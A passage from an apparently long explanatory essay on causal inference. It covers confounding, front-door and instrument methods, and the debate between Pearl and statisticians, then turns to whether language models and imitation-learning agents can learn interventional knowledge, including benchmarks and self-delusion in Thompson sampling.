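Confounded records can also add to what an experiment reveals. In an invented example of Mueller and Pearl's, 49 per cent of men in a randomised trial survive with a drug and 21 per cent survive without it. In a survey, 70 per cent of men choose the drug, and 70 per cent survive whichever they choose. Men who chose the drug and survived make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of all men, which equals the trial's survival rate with the drug, so none of the men who declined it would have survived on it. Yet 70 per cent of the men who declined it survived, so the drug would have killed these men, who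 make up 21 per cent of all men.

Women have nearly the same results as men in the trial, but only 27 per cent of women who choose the drug survive, against 70 per cent of those who decline it. By similar reasoning, the drug saves 28 per cent of women and kills none. Mueller and Pearl picked numbers that give exact answers, but real data would usually give only a range.

### Adjusting for a measured confounder

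An analyst needs stronger assumptions to get a single figure for the effect. If the hospital had recorded severity, the back-door formula would give 0.70 and 0.60. Bareinboim and colleagues show that observational data determine the effect of every intervention when the diagram contains no hidden common causes, but only some effects when it does. They construct two models with the same diagram and the same observational probabilities, but P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other.

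Adjustment relies on the recorded variables accounting for all the confounding, and a rough measurement may not be enough. Suppose the hospital does record severity, but the record is wrong for one patient in five, at random. The true effect is +0.10, but adjusting for recorded severity gives −0.08, which still has the wrong sign. Even with one error in ten, the adjusted effect is −0.01.

Adjustment also requires some treated and some untreated patients at each level of severity, a condition statisticians call positivity. If doctors treated every severe case, the records would not show how severe cases do without the drug.

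### The front-door criterion

Pearl's front-door criterion can work when the confounder is missing from the records altogether. It uses a variable that lies between treatment and outcome. Suppose the drug works only by raising the level of some substance in the blood. The level is high in 75 per cent of treated patients and 25 per cent of untreated ones, regardless of severity, and a high level adds 20 percentage points to the chance of recovery. This is consistent with everything in the first hospital. Its records would show:

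| Recovery rate | Treated | Untreated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High level | 63% | 87% | 75% |
| Low level | 43% | 67% | 55% |

The calculation has two steps. Nothing confounds the drug's effect on the substance, so the analyst can read that effect directly from the records. Severity does confound the effect of the substance on recovery, but only by way of treatment, so adjusting for treatment removes the problem. Half the patients took the drug, so the adjusted rates are the simple averages in the last column. Combining the steps gives

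P(r | do(T=1)) = 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.70

P(r | do(T=0)) = 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.60

These are the right answers, and the analyst never saw a severity column. The general formula, with m for the level of the substance, is

P(r | do(t)) = Σₘ P(m | t) Σₜ′ P(r | t′, m) P(t′)

The method fails if the drug also works in some other way. If half of its benefit did not come through the substance, the formula would give an effect of 5 points instead of 10. It also fails if a hidden cause affects the substance directly. In a real hospital, severe illness might well lower the level of the substance, and the formula would then count some of the illness's harm as an effect of the drug.

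### Instruments

Suppose instead that the pharmacy runs out of the drug on some days, at random. On ordinary days doctors treat half the patients, and 65 per cent of all patients recover. On days without stock nobody gets the drug, and 60 per cent recover. The five-point difference must come from the half who would otherwise have taken the drug, so the effect on them is

(0.65 − 0.60) / (0.5 − 0) = 0.10

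Stock is an instrument here because it affects treatment, is independent of severity, and affects recovery only through treatment. Researchers also use instruments to learn from recorded demonstrations.

We cannot fully verify the last two conditions from the records. If the failed deliveries also left the hospital short of other medicines, and this lowered recovery by another three points on those days, the estimated effect would be 0.16. Dividing by the change in the share of patients treated magnifies such errors. If shortages lowered that share by only five points, a one-point drop in recovery unrelated to the treatment would add 20 points to the estimate.

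The estimate also applies only to patients whose treatment the instrument changes. Say the drug adds 15 points for severe cases and 5 for mild ones, an average of 10. The calculation would give 13, because four in five of the patients who miss out are severe cases. This interpretation holds only if the instrument never pushes anyone's treatment in the opposite direction, a condition called monotonicity. Aronow and Sävje (2020) note in a review of *The Book of Why* that a causal diagram cannot express monotonicity, because its arrows show whether an effect exists but not its direction.

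Social scientists often use instruments, but they disagree about how often the conditions hold. A reader who teaches econometrics wrote in the comments on a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman that the assumptions are untenable in almost all practical applications. Another reader replied by defending changes in schooling laws as an instrument for the effect of education on wages, arguing that everyone can at least see the assumption and debate it.

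### What independences reveal about the diagram

Each causal diagram implies that certain variables are independent, perhaps after conditioning on others, and observational data can sometimes count against a diagram by contradicting this. But different diagrams can imply the same independences, which makes them Markov equivalent. Wang and colleagues give the examples A → B → C and A ← B → C. In both, A and C are independent given B, and no test of independence can distinguish the two diagrams.

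Markov equivalent diagrams can imply different effects for the same intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues compare the chain X → Z → Y with its reverse, X ← Z ← Y. Suppose that each variable is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that each link copies the value correctly 90 per cent of the time. Both chains then produce data with the same distribution. Setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.82 in the first chain, but 0.5 in the second, where X has no effect on Y.

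Colliders are easier to detect. In A → B ← C, A and C are independent until one conditions on B, as with the coins and the bell. We can therefore tell the two hospitals apart if the records include the pharmacy's stock. In the first hospital, treatment is a collider because stock and severity both affect it. Untreated patients there recover 72 per cent of the time on ordinary days, when they are mostly mild cases, and 60 per cent on days without stock, when they include everyone. In the second hospital, untreated patients recover 72 per cent of the time on both kinds of day.

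This test needs assumptions too. The gap in the first hospital points to a hidden confounder only if stock does not affect recovery in some other way. The lack of a gap in the second is evidence against one only if opposing influences do not happen to cancel, an assumption called faithfulness. Faithfulness failed in the less selective version of the first hospital, where a drug that worked showed no association with recovery.

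Wang and colleagues explain that exact cancellations have measure zero, but near-cancellations can make up a substantial part of the possible distributions. With limited data, an analyst may be unable to tell a near-cancellation from true independence.

### Statisticians' objections

In the comments on his review, *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), Gelman doubted that there are many independences to find, writing that everything connects to everything else in the problems he has worked on, so they have no sparse structure to discover. He also doubted that the do-operator "makes sense as a general construct", and objected to the suggestion that scientists needed Pearl's methods to answer causal questions. He had recommended that Pearl recognise how people solve real causal problems with regression, machine learning and other statistical tools.

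Pearl (2019) replied, in *More on Gelman's views of causal inference*, that those tools cannot represent causal assumptions and so cannot solve any causal problem. Gelman agreed that data analysis alone cannot solve one, and explained that he had meant the tools together with substantive assumptions. So they agreed about the two hospitals, but still disagreed about whether researchers need Pearl's formal language. Pearl challenged Gelman and his readers to work through a case where education affects skill and skill alone affects salary, and later wrote that nobody had tried. If there is no hidden common cause, the answer is just the distribution of salary given education, so the exercise is mainly about stating assumptions.

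Wang and colleagues describe two cases that cause problems for the do-operator. In the first, which concerns the effect of obesity on heart disease, setting obesity to zero is not a well-defined intervention, because people can lose weight through exercise, surgery or illness, with different consequences for the heart. In the second, an intervention changes more than its target, for example when patients behave differently because they know they are taking a drug. A defender of the operator can specify the intervention more narrowly or add the side effect to the model, but only after someone has noticed the problem.

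Aronow and Sävje think the main difficulty is choosing the causal diagram. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer, and Jerome Cornfield disagreed. Drawing a diagram of each view would have clarified the dispute without settling it. Pearl accepts that his methods depend on the diagram being right. In an interview with the statistician David Hand, he said that every causal inference depends on its assumptions, and that the choice is whether to open them to scrutiny.

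Cornfield's sensitivity analysis helped settle the smoking debate by estimating how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. For a gene to explain all of that difference, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Aronow and Sävje note that Fisher was right that genes confound the relationship, but that the confounding is weak and a diagram cannot show this weakness.

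The same question is useful in the hospital. For the drug to be harmless on average, severity would have to account for the whole 14-percentage-point gap. If severe cases are 40 percentage points less likely to recover than mild ones, their share among treated patients would have to be at least 35 percentage points higher than among untreated patients. A doctor who works there may know whether that difference is plausible.

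Aronow and Sävje also defend the special status of randomised experiments, because even a determined sceptic can check whether the researchers followed the protocol. We cannot distinguish the first two hospitals even with a million patient records, but a trial that assigned 200 patients by coin toss would identify the right one about 96 times in 100.

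## Can a model that learns only from text or recordings know what interventions do?

Suppose that a language model trains on the first hospital's records and on reports of a trial in which researchers assigned the same drug to similar patients by coin toss. In the trial, 70 per cent of treated patients and 60 per cent of untreated patients recovered. The model has never treated anyone, and its training still consists of predicting the next word. But the best prediction of a treated patient's probability of recovery is 0.70, the interventional figure, when the preceding text describes treatment assigned by coin toss, and 0.58 when it describes treatment chosen by a doctor.

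Data like these are passive, because the learner did not generate them, but they record somebody else's interventions, so they are not observational. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that the data in a scientific paper do not become observational when someone reads the paper instead of writing it. The internet is full of records of interventions, from journal articles to accounts of debugging a program. *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction* (Butkus and Kriegeskorte, 2025) gives an example from fiction, in which Alice in Wonderland drinks from a bottle, shrinks, and then eats a cake to see whether it will make her grow.

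The text does have to indicate how each patient's treatment was decided. If a tenth of the cases come from the trial and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, the best prediction for a treated patient is 0.9 × 0.58 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.592. For an untreated patient it is 0.708, so the drug still looks harmful.

### Pearl's change of mind

Pearl had long argued that systems that only fit functions to data cannot answer questions about interventions. In Mackenzie's interview *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023), he said that ChatGPT had made him reconsider his proof. He had not allowed for training text that contains causal information, which a program can cite without experiencing the underlying data. When the data are text, he said, the restrictions between the levels of his ladder of causation no longer hold.

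The causal hierarchy theorem still holds. It concerns variables such as treatment and recovery, whereas a language model's variables are words, so a sentence about an intervention is part of its observational data. Tiehen points out in *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test* that the word "cause" is as visible in the training text as the word "red", even though causal relations in the world may be unobservable.

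Pearl's test case was a story about a firing squad in which a captain signals, two soldiers fire, and the prisoner dies. The test question was whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had held his fire. The correct answer is no, because the second soldier would still have shot him. ChatGPT first remarked on the danger of shooting people, but after more prompting it gave an answer that Pearl graded A+.

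However, he thought ChatGPT had no causal model in which to place new knowledge, so a user with a similarly structured problem about inoculations would have to start prompting from scratch. He put reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program can learn that one move wins more often than another, but he said it cannot infer anything about a third move it has not tried, or about the effect of combining two actions.

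Tiehen expects language models to eventually pass Pearl's "mini-Turing test", in which a machine must answer causal questions about a simple story as well as a three-year-old can. But Tiehen thinks they could do so without grasping interventions at all, by relying on people who act, imagine alternatives and write about both.

### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, turned a similar suspicion into a formal conjecture. One of their examples is the correlation of 0.791 between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates per head, for which national wealth is a plausible common cause. In a simplified version, toss three fair coins for each country. It eats a lot of chocolate if the first and third coins land heads, and has many laureates if the second and third do. The third coin stands for wealth. Then

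P(many laureates | much chocolate) = 1/2

P(many laureates | do(much chocolate)) = 1/4

A table of countries' chocolate consumption and Nobel laureates shows what share of high-chocolate countries have many laureates. The table alone doesn't show what share would have many if every country were made to eat a lot of chocolate. But anyone who also reads that wealth drives both, and that chocolate does nothing for science, can work out that this share would equal the overall share of countries with many laureates.

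Zečević and colleagues treat such a sentence as a variable in a second causal model. They call this model "meta" if its observational probabilities give the answers to interventional questions about the first. They conjecture that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the fact appeared in its training text and repeating it minimises the training error. Such a model would be a "causal parrot" and would learn false causal claims in the same way as true ones.

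In their tests, older models often failed at questions like "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" GPT-3 got 9 of 20 such questions right. GPT-4 got all of them right, though the researchers suspected that their published questions had been in its training data. They also conceded that proving the conjecture would require tracing the causal facts behind the training text, which they considered infeasible or extremely difficult.

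It is also unclear what counts as a fact. Suppose a model learns from many examples how to work out the effect of an intervention from a causal diagram, and then applies the method to a new diagram. If the conjecture means that the training text must have contained the particular answer, the model should never be able to do this. If general methods also count as facts, the conjecture rules out very little and would also describe most statistics students.

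In *Words as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) takes a much more favourable view of learning from text. A language model is trained on similar passages in many contexts, and training adjusts it according to which words make a difference to what follows. Pietsch compares this to the experimental method, in which a scientist varies one circumstance at a time. He adds that the training text must be adequately chosen for the result to represent causes in the world. That condition is hard to meet. In the hospital's records, severity varies along with treatment, so comparing treated and untreated patients changes two circumstances at once.

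### A transformer that worked out unseen answers

The strict version of the parrot conjecture is testable if the experimenters write all of the training text themselves. Butkus and Kriegeskorte did this with an artificial language about small causal models. Each model has four variables, and each variable follows the equation

Vⱼ = wⱼⱼ + Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ⱼ₎ wᵢⱼVᵢ + Uⱼ

where Uⱼ is random noise. There are four constants and six possible links, each equal to −1, 0 or 1, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 models.

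The researchers generated two kinds of text. A data string contains a four-letter code that identifies a model, up to two interventions, and one noisy set of values for the variables. An inference string identifies a model and contains one or two observations, up to two interventions, and the correct counterfactual answer. For example, if V₂ = 1 + V₁ + U₂ and the observed values are V₁ = 2 and V₂ = 3.2, then the noise U₂ is 0.2. If V₁ had been 0, V₂ would have been 1.2.

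A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, learned to predict the next item in these strings. For 1,000 of the causal models, it saw only data strings, never a counterfactual answer. When Butkus and Kriegeskorte asked it counterfactual questions about those models, its mean error was 0.016, compared with 2.237 for always guessing the average answer. Its error was almost the same, 0.017, on models for which it had seen both kinds of string.

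So the transformer could combine the data for a particular causal model with a method of inference learned from the others, without having seen the answers for that model. The researchers also looked for the causal models inside the network. A linear decoder could read the causal models' weights from the network's internal activity with 50 to 100 per cent accuracy, depending on the weight, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. In one example, they altered that activity so that the decoder read a link's weight as 1 instead of 0, and the network's answers changed to match the altered causal model.

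This counts against the strict conjecture, but it doesn't show that a model can overcome hidden confounding. The data strings included interventions, labelled as such. All four variables were recorded, their noise terms were independent, and each variable could affect only later ones. With that structure, ordinary regression could estimate the weights even without the interventions. A test equivalent to the first hospital would need a fifth variable that affected two of the others and never appeared in any string.

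### An agent that copied an experimenter

Lampinen and colleagues asked whether passive training could teach a model how to find causes, rather than teach it facts about particular causes. They compare this to a student who reads a textbook about past experiments and then successfully carries out new ones.

Their main task has five variables, A to E, and a new causal diagram in every episode. An expert first intervenes on each variable in turn and watches what happens. The expert then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and uses the results to choose the best intervention. The agent learns only by behaviour cloning from the expert's recorded actions.

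In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated through a common cause. The researchers then tested the agent on diagrams in which D had the strongest influence on E. The agent ran its own experiments and obtained close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the best ones more closely than those of four simpler rules did. Two of these rules used correlations, one repeated the experiment that had produced the highest value of the goal variable, and one used the experiment that had changed that variable most.

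The agent had to intervene during the test, and it could not do the task properly when it could only watch. It had learned a procedure from the recordings, and following that procedure gave it the missing causal information each time. The same approach worked with ten variables when a cue marked five of them as relevant. The agent experimented on the right five even if it had never seen that combination.

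Copying worked partly because the expert acted on experimental results that the agent could also see. An expert with private information would have been harder to copy.

Explanations also helped. In another environment, the rewarded object in training was always unusual in colour, shape and texture at once, so agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those that learned explanations about texture chose by texture. The rewards were the same in each case, so the difference came from the explanations. A wrong explanation would presumably have taught the wrong rule just as effectively.

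Lampinen and colleagues ran a similar test on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They gave it four worked examples in which the relevant feature was always one of two. Chinchilla could then identify the relevant feature when it was a third one, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. These tests used small worlds with few possible experiments. The researchers say that active learning usually works better and that confounding remains a problem for passive learners.

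### What a robust agent must have learned

Pearl doubted that a system without a causal model could generalise. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved the related claim that any system that generalises well enough must have learned a causal model, whatever its design.

In their setting, an agent sees some variables, makes a decision, and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the environment. A local intervention then changes a variable in the environment by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as setting it to a constant or flipping it. Random mixtures of these interventions are also allowed. The agent knows what has changed but is not retrained. Its regret is the best possible expected payoff minus its own expected payoff.

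According to the theorem, if an agent has zero regret under every such change, its decisions determine the causal diagram and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the payoff. If its regret is small, its decisions determine an approximate model, with an error that grows in proportion to the regret, and some weak causal links may be impossible to detect. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under these changes.

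A forecaster's decisions can reveal a causal quantity. Suppose a forecaster at the first hospital predicts whether a patient will recover, knowing nothing about that patient, and scores a point for being right. Everyone now gets the drug, but with probability q an accident makes recovery impossible, so the chance of recovery is 0.70 × (1 − q). A perfect forecaster predicts recovery while this chance is above 1/2, and switches to predicting no recovery at q = 2/7. Anyone who sees where the switch occurs can calculate 0.5 / (1 − 2/7) = 0.70, which is P(R=1 | do(T=1)).

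A forecaster who relied on the hospital's records would use 0.58 instead, and would switch too early, at a q of about 0.14. If q were 0.2, this forecaster would predict failure and be right 44 per cent of the time, whereas predicting recovery would be right 56 per cent of the time. The proof uses many such switching points to reconstruct the whole causal model.

The theorem has demanding conditions:

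- The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including those it cannot see, such as severity.
- The best decision must depend on the environment's probabilities.
- The decision must not influence the parts of the environment that affect the payoff. Forecasting recovery qualifies, but choosing a treatment does not.
- There are exceptions for finely tuned environments, though these have measure zero.

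Richens and Everitt expected to be able to drop the third condition, and the survey *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a later paper that extends the result by dropping it. Richens and Everitt's framework does not naturally cover changes in how cases enter the data, the subject of Berkson's hospital example.

None of this explains how an agent could acquire the causal model. Richens and Everitt note that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify, even if it would be rewarded for doing so. No training method could therefore produce a robust forecaster from the first hospital's two columns alone. If a language model turns out to be robust under many interventions, it must have got the causal information from a source such as reports of experiments, explanations, sound assumptions or its own experiments. The theorem is also about what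 one could deduce from the agent's decisions, and does not require the network to contain a recognisable causal diagram.

### Do current models notice confounding?

A model that has read a great deal about confounding may still miss it in a new data set. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a benchmark called CausalPitfalls. The benchmark has 75 data sets simulated from known causal models, covering fifteen kinds of problem, including Simpson's paradox and Berkson's selection effect. Each problem comes with five versions of the question. For Simpson's paradox, the easiest version names the confounder and asks the model to adjust for it, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome.

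The best of ten models, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 41 per cent when it worked from the raw data and 43 per cent when it could write code. On the confounding and selection problems, code raised its score from 41 to 62 per cent. Without code, it averaged 61 per cent on the easiest questions across all problems and 18 per cent on the hardest, so its performance depended heavily on hints from someone who already knew the pitfall.

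Text can also mislead a model about the data it is given. Du and colleagues gave three models data about a drink that was either good or bad for health. Whatever the data showed, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink beneficial when it was called "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was called "UltraSugar". Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged it beneficial every time. A similar weakness is that models can often score well by associating familiar wording with an answer, which *CausalFlip* (2026) addresses with pairs of questions about confounders, chains and colliders.

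These models are now old, and CausalPitfalls left hidden confounders for future work. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve newer agents on stories with accompanying data. Some stories mention a cause that is missing from the data. In one, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate. Soil permeability, which nobody has measured, affects both whether they irrigate and how much soil they lose. The agents could run code, and for some questions the correct response was that the data could not identify the effect.

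Every agent recovered the causal diagram from the story almost perfectly, but they differed in whether they drew the right conclusions from it. Their most common reasoning error was to claim that an unidentifiable effect was identifiable, usually because the story contained an instrument. The subsidy is an instrument, but like the pharmacy's stock in the earlier example, it does not necessarily give the average effect over everyone.

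GPT-6 Astra did best on the pass-or-fail tasks, scoring 96 per cent on an exam modelled on real data sets and 90 per cent on a harder one. Gemma 4 26B did worst, scoring 59 and 47 per cent. Leban and colleagues also found that models that correctly answered nearly all the answerable questions declined to answer only about half of the unanswerable ones.

CausalDS tells its agents about the hidden cause. In *ACED*, agents have to find out for themselves. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, gave each agent a failing production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, with about 25 controls and a budget of 15 experiments. The researchers assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so background knowledge was an unreliable guide. An agent succeeded in fixing the system if its recommendation recovered at least 90 per cent of the best achievable improvement. The fix rates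 for six of the nine kinds of system were:

| Difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confounded signal looks like a cause | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| A filter has selected the records | 56% | 50% | 58% |
| Confounding reverses the apparent direction of an effect | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Two independent causes each need a fix | 6% | 0% | 2% |
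| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The figures for the two GPT models come from only six systems of each kind, with three runs on each, so small differences between them mean little. Overall, GPT-6 Astra fixed 53 per cent of the systems, while a simple script that ranked the controls by correlation with the outcome and then tested them fixed 51 per cent. Agents also had to explain what was wrong, and GPT-6 Astra got both the fix and the explanation right in 43 per cent of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models did so in fewer than 4 per cent.

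The best agents, the GPT-6 models, tested the right controls in the direction that helps in about 90 per cent of their runs, even though confounding could make the records suggest the opposite direction. They more often failed to find the right dose or a necessary second control. This only partly supports Pearl's doubt about combined actions, because GPT-6 Astra did well when two controls worked together. Chen and colleagues caution that they cannot tell from these results whether the failures came from poor causal reasoning, poor statistics or poor search.

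### Which hidden causes text can reveal

Text can reveal a hidden cause that somebody has already noticed. Someone may have written that wealth explains the link between chocolate and Nobel prizes, or that doctors give a certain drug to their sickest patients. A model can learn from such remarks not to treat the correlation as an effect, but they rarely give the size of the effect. In the first hospital, knowing that doctors mostly treated the sicker patients would not be enough to tell whether the drug helps.

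A report of a randomised experiment can give the size of the effect even if nobody knows what the confounder is, because random assignment is independent of unknown causes as well as known ones. A model can rely on such reports only if the patients in the trials resemble those in question and the published trials are not a misleading selection. If researchers publish only the trials in which a drug did well, a model trained on all of them will overestimate the drug's effect.

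Text about similar cases can also help when there is no experiment. The first two hospitals cannot be told apart from their records, but suppose descriptions of medical practice imply a 90% probability that doctors chose whom to treat, as in the first hospital, and a 10% probability that they tossed a coin, as in the second. The expected recovery rate is then 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.58 = 0.688 if everyone gets the drug, and 0.612 if nobody does. Treating everyone is better with these probabilities, though it would be a mistake in the second hospital.

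A model cannot learn from text about a confounder that nobody noticed, that left no trace in what people wrote, and that no reported experiment accounted for. If two possible worlds would produce the same text, a model trained on that text will make the same predictions in both, however large it is. A model that has learned how experiments work could still propose one, as Lampinen and colleagues' agent did when given a new diagram.

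## How does a model come to treat its own choices as evidence?

Lampinen and colleagues' agent could see everything its expert acted on, but many experts know more than their records show, such as a doctor who has examined the patient or a driver who has checked the mirrors. A model trained on such records correctly learns that an expert's action is evidence of what the expert knew. When the model chooses the action itself, the action is no longer evidence of anything, but a model that keeps predicting in the same way will still treat it as evidence. Ortega and colleagues explain this error, known as self-delusion, with a game involving two boxes.

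### Prize or frog

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert gets a tip-off about where the prize is and always opens that box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not the tip-off. Θ denotes the box with the prize, A the opened box and O its contents.

Before the expert moves, a model trained on these records gives each box a probability of 1/2. If the expert then opens Box 1, Bayes' rule gives

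P(Θ=1 | A=1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1

and therefore P(prize | A=1) = 1. The model doesn't need to represent Θ to learn this last figure, since every opened box in the records contained the prize. As a prediction about the expert, it is always right.

Now the model plays the game itself, without a tip-off. It imitates the expert by drawing a box from its own prediction, which is 1/2 for each. If the model conditions on this choice as it did on the expert's, the same calculation gives a probability of 1 that the prize is in whichever box it drew, although the prize will be there only half the time.

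The mistake is to use an equation that no longer applies. The expert's choice depended on where the prize was, but the model's choice depends only on a random draw. The choice is therefore an intervention, which removes the arrow from Θ to A and leaves the probability of each arrangement at 1/2. The back-door formula then gives

P(prize | do(A=1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

This matters even when the expert is imperfect. If the expert opened the right box 80 per cent of the time, the model would predict an 80 per cent chance of finding the prize, but would find it in only half of its games.

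Ortega and colleagues stress that the correction depends on knowing the causal order. Suppose instead that nobody gives tip-offs, and an assistant waits to see which box the player picks and then puts the prize in it. The records would look the same, but the choice would determine where the prize is, so P(prize | do(A=1)) would be 1. As with the two hospitals, we cannot tell from the records alone which calculation is right.

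### One factor in Bayes' rule

The general form of the error is easiest to see by writing out what a model should infer about a hidden situation θ after an action a and an observation o. Expert data come about in three steps: the situation arises, the expert acts on it, and something happens. Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps gives

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where the sign ∝ means "proportional to", so that the results for all values of θ still have to add up to 1. An intervention replaces the middle factor with a rule that doesn't depend on θ. The factor is then the same for every θ and cancels, which leaves

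P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The only difference is P(a | θ), the likelihood of the action. The action still appears in the last factor, because the model needs a record of it to interpret what happened next.

In the first hospital, a model that counts its own choice of the drug as evidence puts the chance of severe illness at 80 per cent. If the patient then recovers, this multiplies the odds of severe illness by 0.5/0.9, and the chance falls to 69 per cent. The right figure is 36 per cent, because the recovery is the only real evidence, and it suggests a mild illness.

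The idea goes back to *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008), which describes a statistician who observes one data point, updates her model, and then uses the model to simulate a second point. She wouldn't update on the simulated point, because it only reflects what she already thinks. But suppose the source of the data takes her simulated point as an input and produces a third point that depends on it. She now needs the simulated point to interpret the third one, but she still shouldn't count it as evidence. Treating it as an intervention meets both requirements.

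Ortega and colleagues compare this to how the brain handles movement. When the motor system issues a command, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, so that the brain doesn't mistake its own action for something happening outside. Some neuroscientists think this is why people can't tickle themselves.

### A slot machine with five arms

In the box game, finding a frog immediately reveals that the prize is in the other box. Noisy outcomes give weaker evidence, so self-delusion can last much longer. Ortega and colleagues demonstrate this with a multi-armed bandit, a slot machine with several levers, or arms. The best of its five arms pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. The model knows all these probabilities but not which arm is best, and it samples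 each action from its prediction of what the expert would do next.

Suppose the model pulls Arm 3. If it counts the pull as evidence, its odds that Arm 3 is best, relative to any other single arm, rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. A win then multiplies these odds by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and a loss by 1/3.

| Change in the odds for the pulled arm | Pull counted as evidence | Pull treated as an intervention |
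|---|---|---|
| After a win | × 18 | × 3 |
| After a loss | × 2 | × 1/3 |

Counting the pull as evidence therefore makes the arm look better even when it loses. Each arm starts with a 20 per cent chance of being the best. After one losing pull, Arm 3's chance rises to 33 per cent, when it should fall to 8 per cent. After five losing pulls in a row it reaches 89 per cent, when it should be 0.1 per cent.

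The report by Ortega and colleagues prints three runs of twenty pulls for each method. Arm 1 is the best arm throughout:

| Run | Pulls counted as evidence | Pulls treated as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34333 33333 33333 33333 | 14431 11531 11411 11111 |
| 2 | 21212 11111 11111 11111 | 54534 53323 11155 11111 |
| 3 | 55222 25241 22222 22225 | 21115 45414 51111 14111 |

With pulls treated as interventions, the model tries several arms and then settles on Arm 1, the right arm, which it pulls nine, eight and eight times in the last ten rounds of the three runs. With pulls counted as evidence, it settles sooner, but on Arm 1 in only one of the three runs. In the first run it never tries Arm 1 and pulls Arm 3 nineteen times, although only 5 of the 20 pulls in that run produce a reward.

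A wrong conclusion of this kind sustains itself. A model that is almost certain Arm 3 is the best arm will pull it in six rounds out of ten, and the arm that is actually best in only one. Even after accounting for the typical wins and losses on both arms, the odds the model gives Arm 3 over the actual best arm grow by a factor of about 1.7 per round.

Suppose the model never saw any payouts and drew each action from a prediction based on its previous actions. This would be equivalent to picking one of five experts at random, each convinced that a different arm is best, and imitating that expert for the whole game. The model would settle on the best arm one time in five. Payouts improve those chances, but the model gives each payout less weight than the pull before it.

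Six short runs are only an illustration, but an earlier simulation in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) gave the same result. It used two possible environments, one producing mostly 1s and the other mostly 0s. In each environment, the suitable expert chose the favoured symbol 90 per cent of the time, while the environment produced it only 60 per cent of the time. An agent that learned from its own actions multiplied the odds of the expert favouring a symbol by 9 each time it chose that symbol, but by only 1.5 each time it observed it. This agent converged on the right expert in some runs and the wrong one in others. An agent that treated its actions as interventions always found the right expert. Actions did not affect observations in this simulation, so the observations alone were enough to identify the right expert.

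### Thompson sampling

Both kinds of agent choose their actions by the same formula:

P(next action) = Σ_θ P(action | θ) × P(θ | history)

A simple way to sample an action from this sum is to draw a guess θ from the current probabilities, then do what the expert would do if the guess were right. *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (Ortega and Braun, 2013) identifies this procedure, with past actions treated as interventions, as a general form of Thompson sampling. Thompson proposed the original method in 1933 for comparing two drugs. If the evidence so far gives one drug a 70 per cent chance of being better, 70 per cent of the next patients get it and 30 per cent get the other. Fewer patients receive the drug that looks worse, but an unlucky start doesn't rule it out for good.

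After acting, one of the two kinds of agent counts its random guess as evidence that the guess was right, while the other changes its probabilities only when it sees the outcome. As Ortega and Braun put it, an agent can be surprised by its observations, but not by actions it chose itself. Thompson sampling, usually presented as a rule of thumb for balancing exploration against reward, follows here from imitating an expert while using the correct formula for one's own past actions.

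Ortega and Braun proved in their 2008 paper that such an agent's behaviour converges to that of the right expert if the set of candidate experts is finite and two other conditions hold. First, the evidence against wrong candidates must not fluctuate too much from run to run. Second, if acting as the right expert does would never reveal that a candidate is wrong, that candidate must end up recommending the same actions as the right expert.

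They also tested the method on bandits with ten arms, averaging the results over 1,000 games of 1,000 pulls each. It eventually did as well as Gittins indices, a method that plans ahead to choose the most valuable pull. Gittins indices earned more in the early rounds but took several hours to compute beforehand.

Thompson sampling can also be very slow. Ortega and Braun describe a task that gives a reward only after k identical moves in a row, where the agent doesn't know whether the right move is A or B. A planner would try A k times and learn the answer. The Thompson sampler guesses again at every step, in effect at random, so it needs about 2^k moves to complete a row by chance. For k = 10, it needs roughly a thousand moves instead of ten. Keeping the same guess for several steps would help, though Ortega and Braun note that this can also fail if the environment keeps changing.

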